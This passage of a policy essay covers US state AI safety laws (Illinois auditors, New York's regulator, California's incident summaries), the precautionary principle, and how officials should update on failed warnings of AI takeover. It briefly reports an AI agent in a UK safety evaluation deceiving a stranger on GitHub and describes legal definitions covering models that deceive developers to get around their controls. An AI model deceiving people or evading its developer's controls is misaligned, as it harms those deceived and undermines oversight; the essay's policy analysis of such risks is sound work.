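The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* adds an outside check by giving auditors access to unredacted documents and forbidding developers from making the auditors' pay depend on the result. The auditors check whether the developer has complied with the law, including its duty to follow its framework, but they don't have to judge whether its thresholds are low enough. The developer also chooses the auditor, who may hope to be hired again the next year.

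New York relies more on its regulator. The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) creates an office in the Department of Financial Services that can add reporting requirements without new legislation.

#### What the states will learn

The laws define a critical safety incident narrowly. A model deceiving its developer to get around the developer's controls counts only if it happens outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. All other kinds of incident require a death, an injury or an actual catastrophe. The agent in the UK safety evaluation deceived a stranger on GitHub, so its developer probably wouldn't have had to report it under any of these laws. Officials who want early evidence about loss of control may need to require reports of near misses as well.

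California must produce its first anonymised summary of incidents by 1 January 2027, followed by New York in 2028 and Illinois in 2029. The individual reports are exempt from public records laws, so outside researchers will have trouble checking the summaries. California's Department of Technology must also review the law's definitions every year and recommend changes. This annual review partly addresses Newsom's objection to fixed thresholds, though the legislature would still have to adopt the changes.

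### False alarms and missed warnings

Officials risk missing a real danger if they wait and regulating an imaginary one if they act. The European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings* collects cases in which governments faced this choice, such as lead in petrol. In *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, a chapter of the 2013 volume, Hansen and Tickner note that most of the cases in the series are warnings that did not lead to preventive action. Critics of precaution instead expect public fear to lead governments to regulate minor or imaginary risks. BusinessGreen's *Evidence backs greater role for environmental 'precautionary principle'* reports the agency's finding that scientists' early alarms about new technologies are rarely false.

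This is encouraging for people who warn about AI, but it doesn't show how often such warnings are right. A collection of late lessons will contain many warnings that came true, because people tend to forget the ones that didn't. It is hard to tell a false alarm from a successful response, since no disaster follows either. Researchers could also measure the harm from lead while people were still using it, but a sudden loss of control over AI might leave no time for that.

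An official can still work out how many false alarms would be acceptable. In the earlier example, acting now was worthwhile above a 2% chance, so one correct warning in 50 would be enough. If acting cost 100, at least one warning in five would have to be correct. Even a poor record of warnings can therefore justify a cheap measure, such as incident reporting, but an expensive restriction needs a much better record.

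#### What a failed warning should change

If AI hasn't taken over by November 2029, some people will conclude that Christiano was wrong to warn of a "high risk" within three years, and they may ignore his later warnings. It is unclear how strongly failed warnings about AI affect belief in later ones, but decision-makers can calculate how much they should.

Suppose an official thinks it equally likely that Christiano's estimate is right and that there is no risk at all. If "high" means 30%, three years without a takeover should lower the official's confidence in the estimate from 50% to 41%, because even a correct 30% warning doesn't come true 70% of the time. If "high" means 90%, confidence should fall to 9%. Three separate 30% warnings that all did not come true would lower it from 50% to 26%. Officials should therefore ask for a number when they hear the warning.

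A failed warning should reduce belief in other advocates' warnings only to the extent that those warnings rely on the same reasoning. Officials should also record what people did in response to the warning. If Christiano's warning led companies to adopt safeguards that cut the chance of a takeover from 30% to 15%, three years without a takeover should lower confidence in his original estimate only to 46%.
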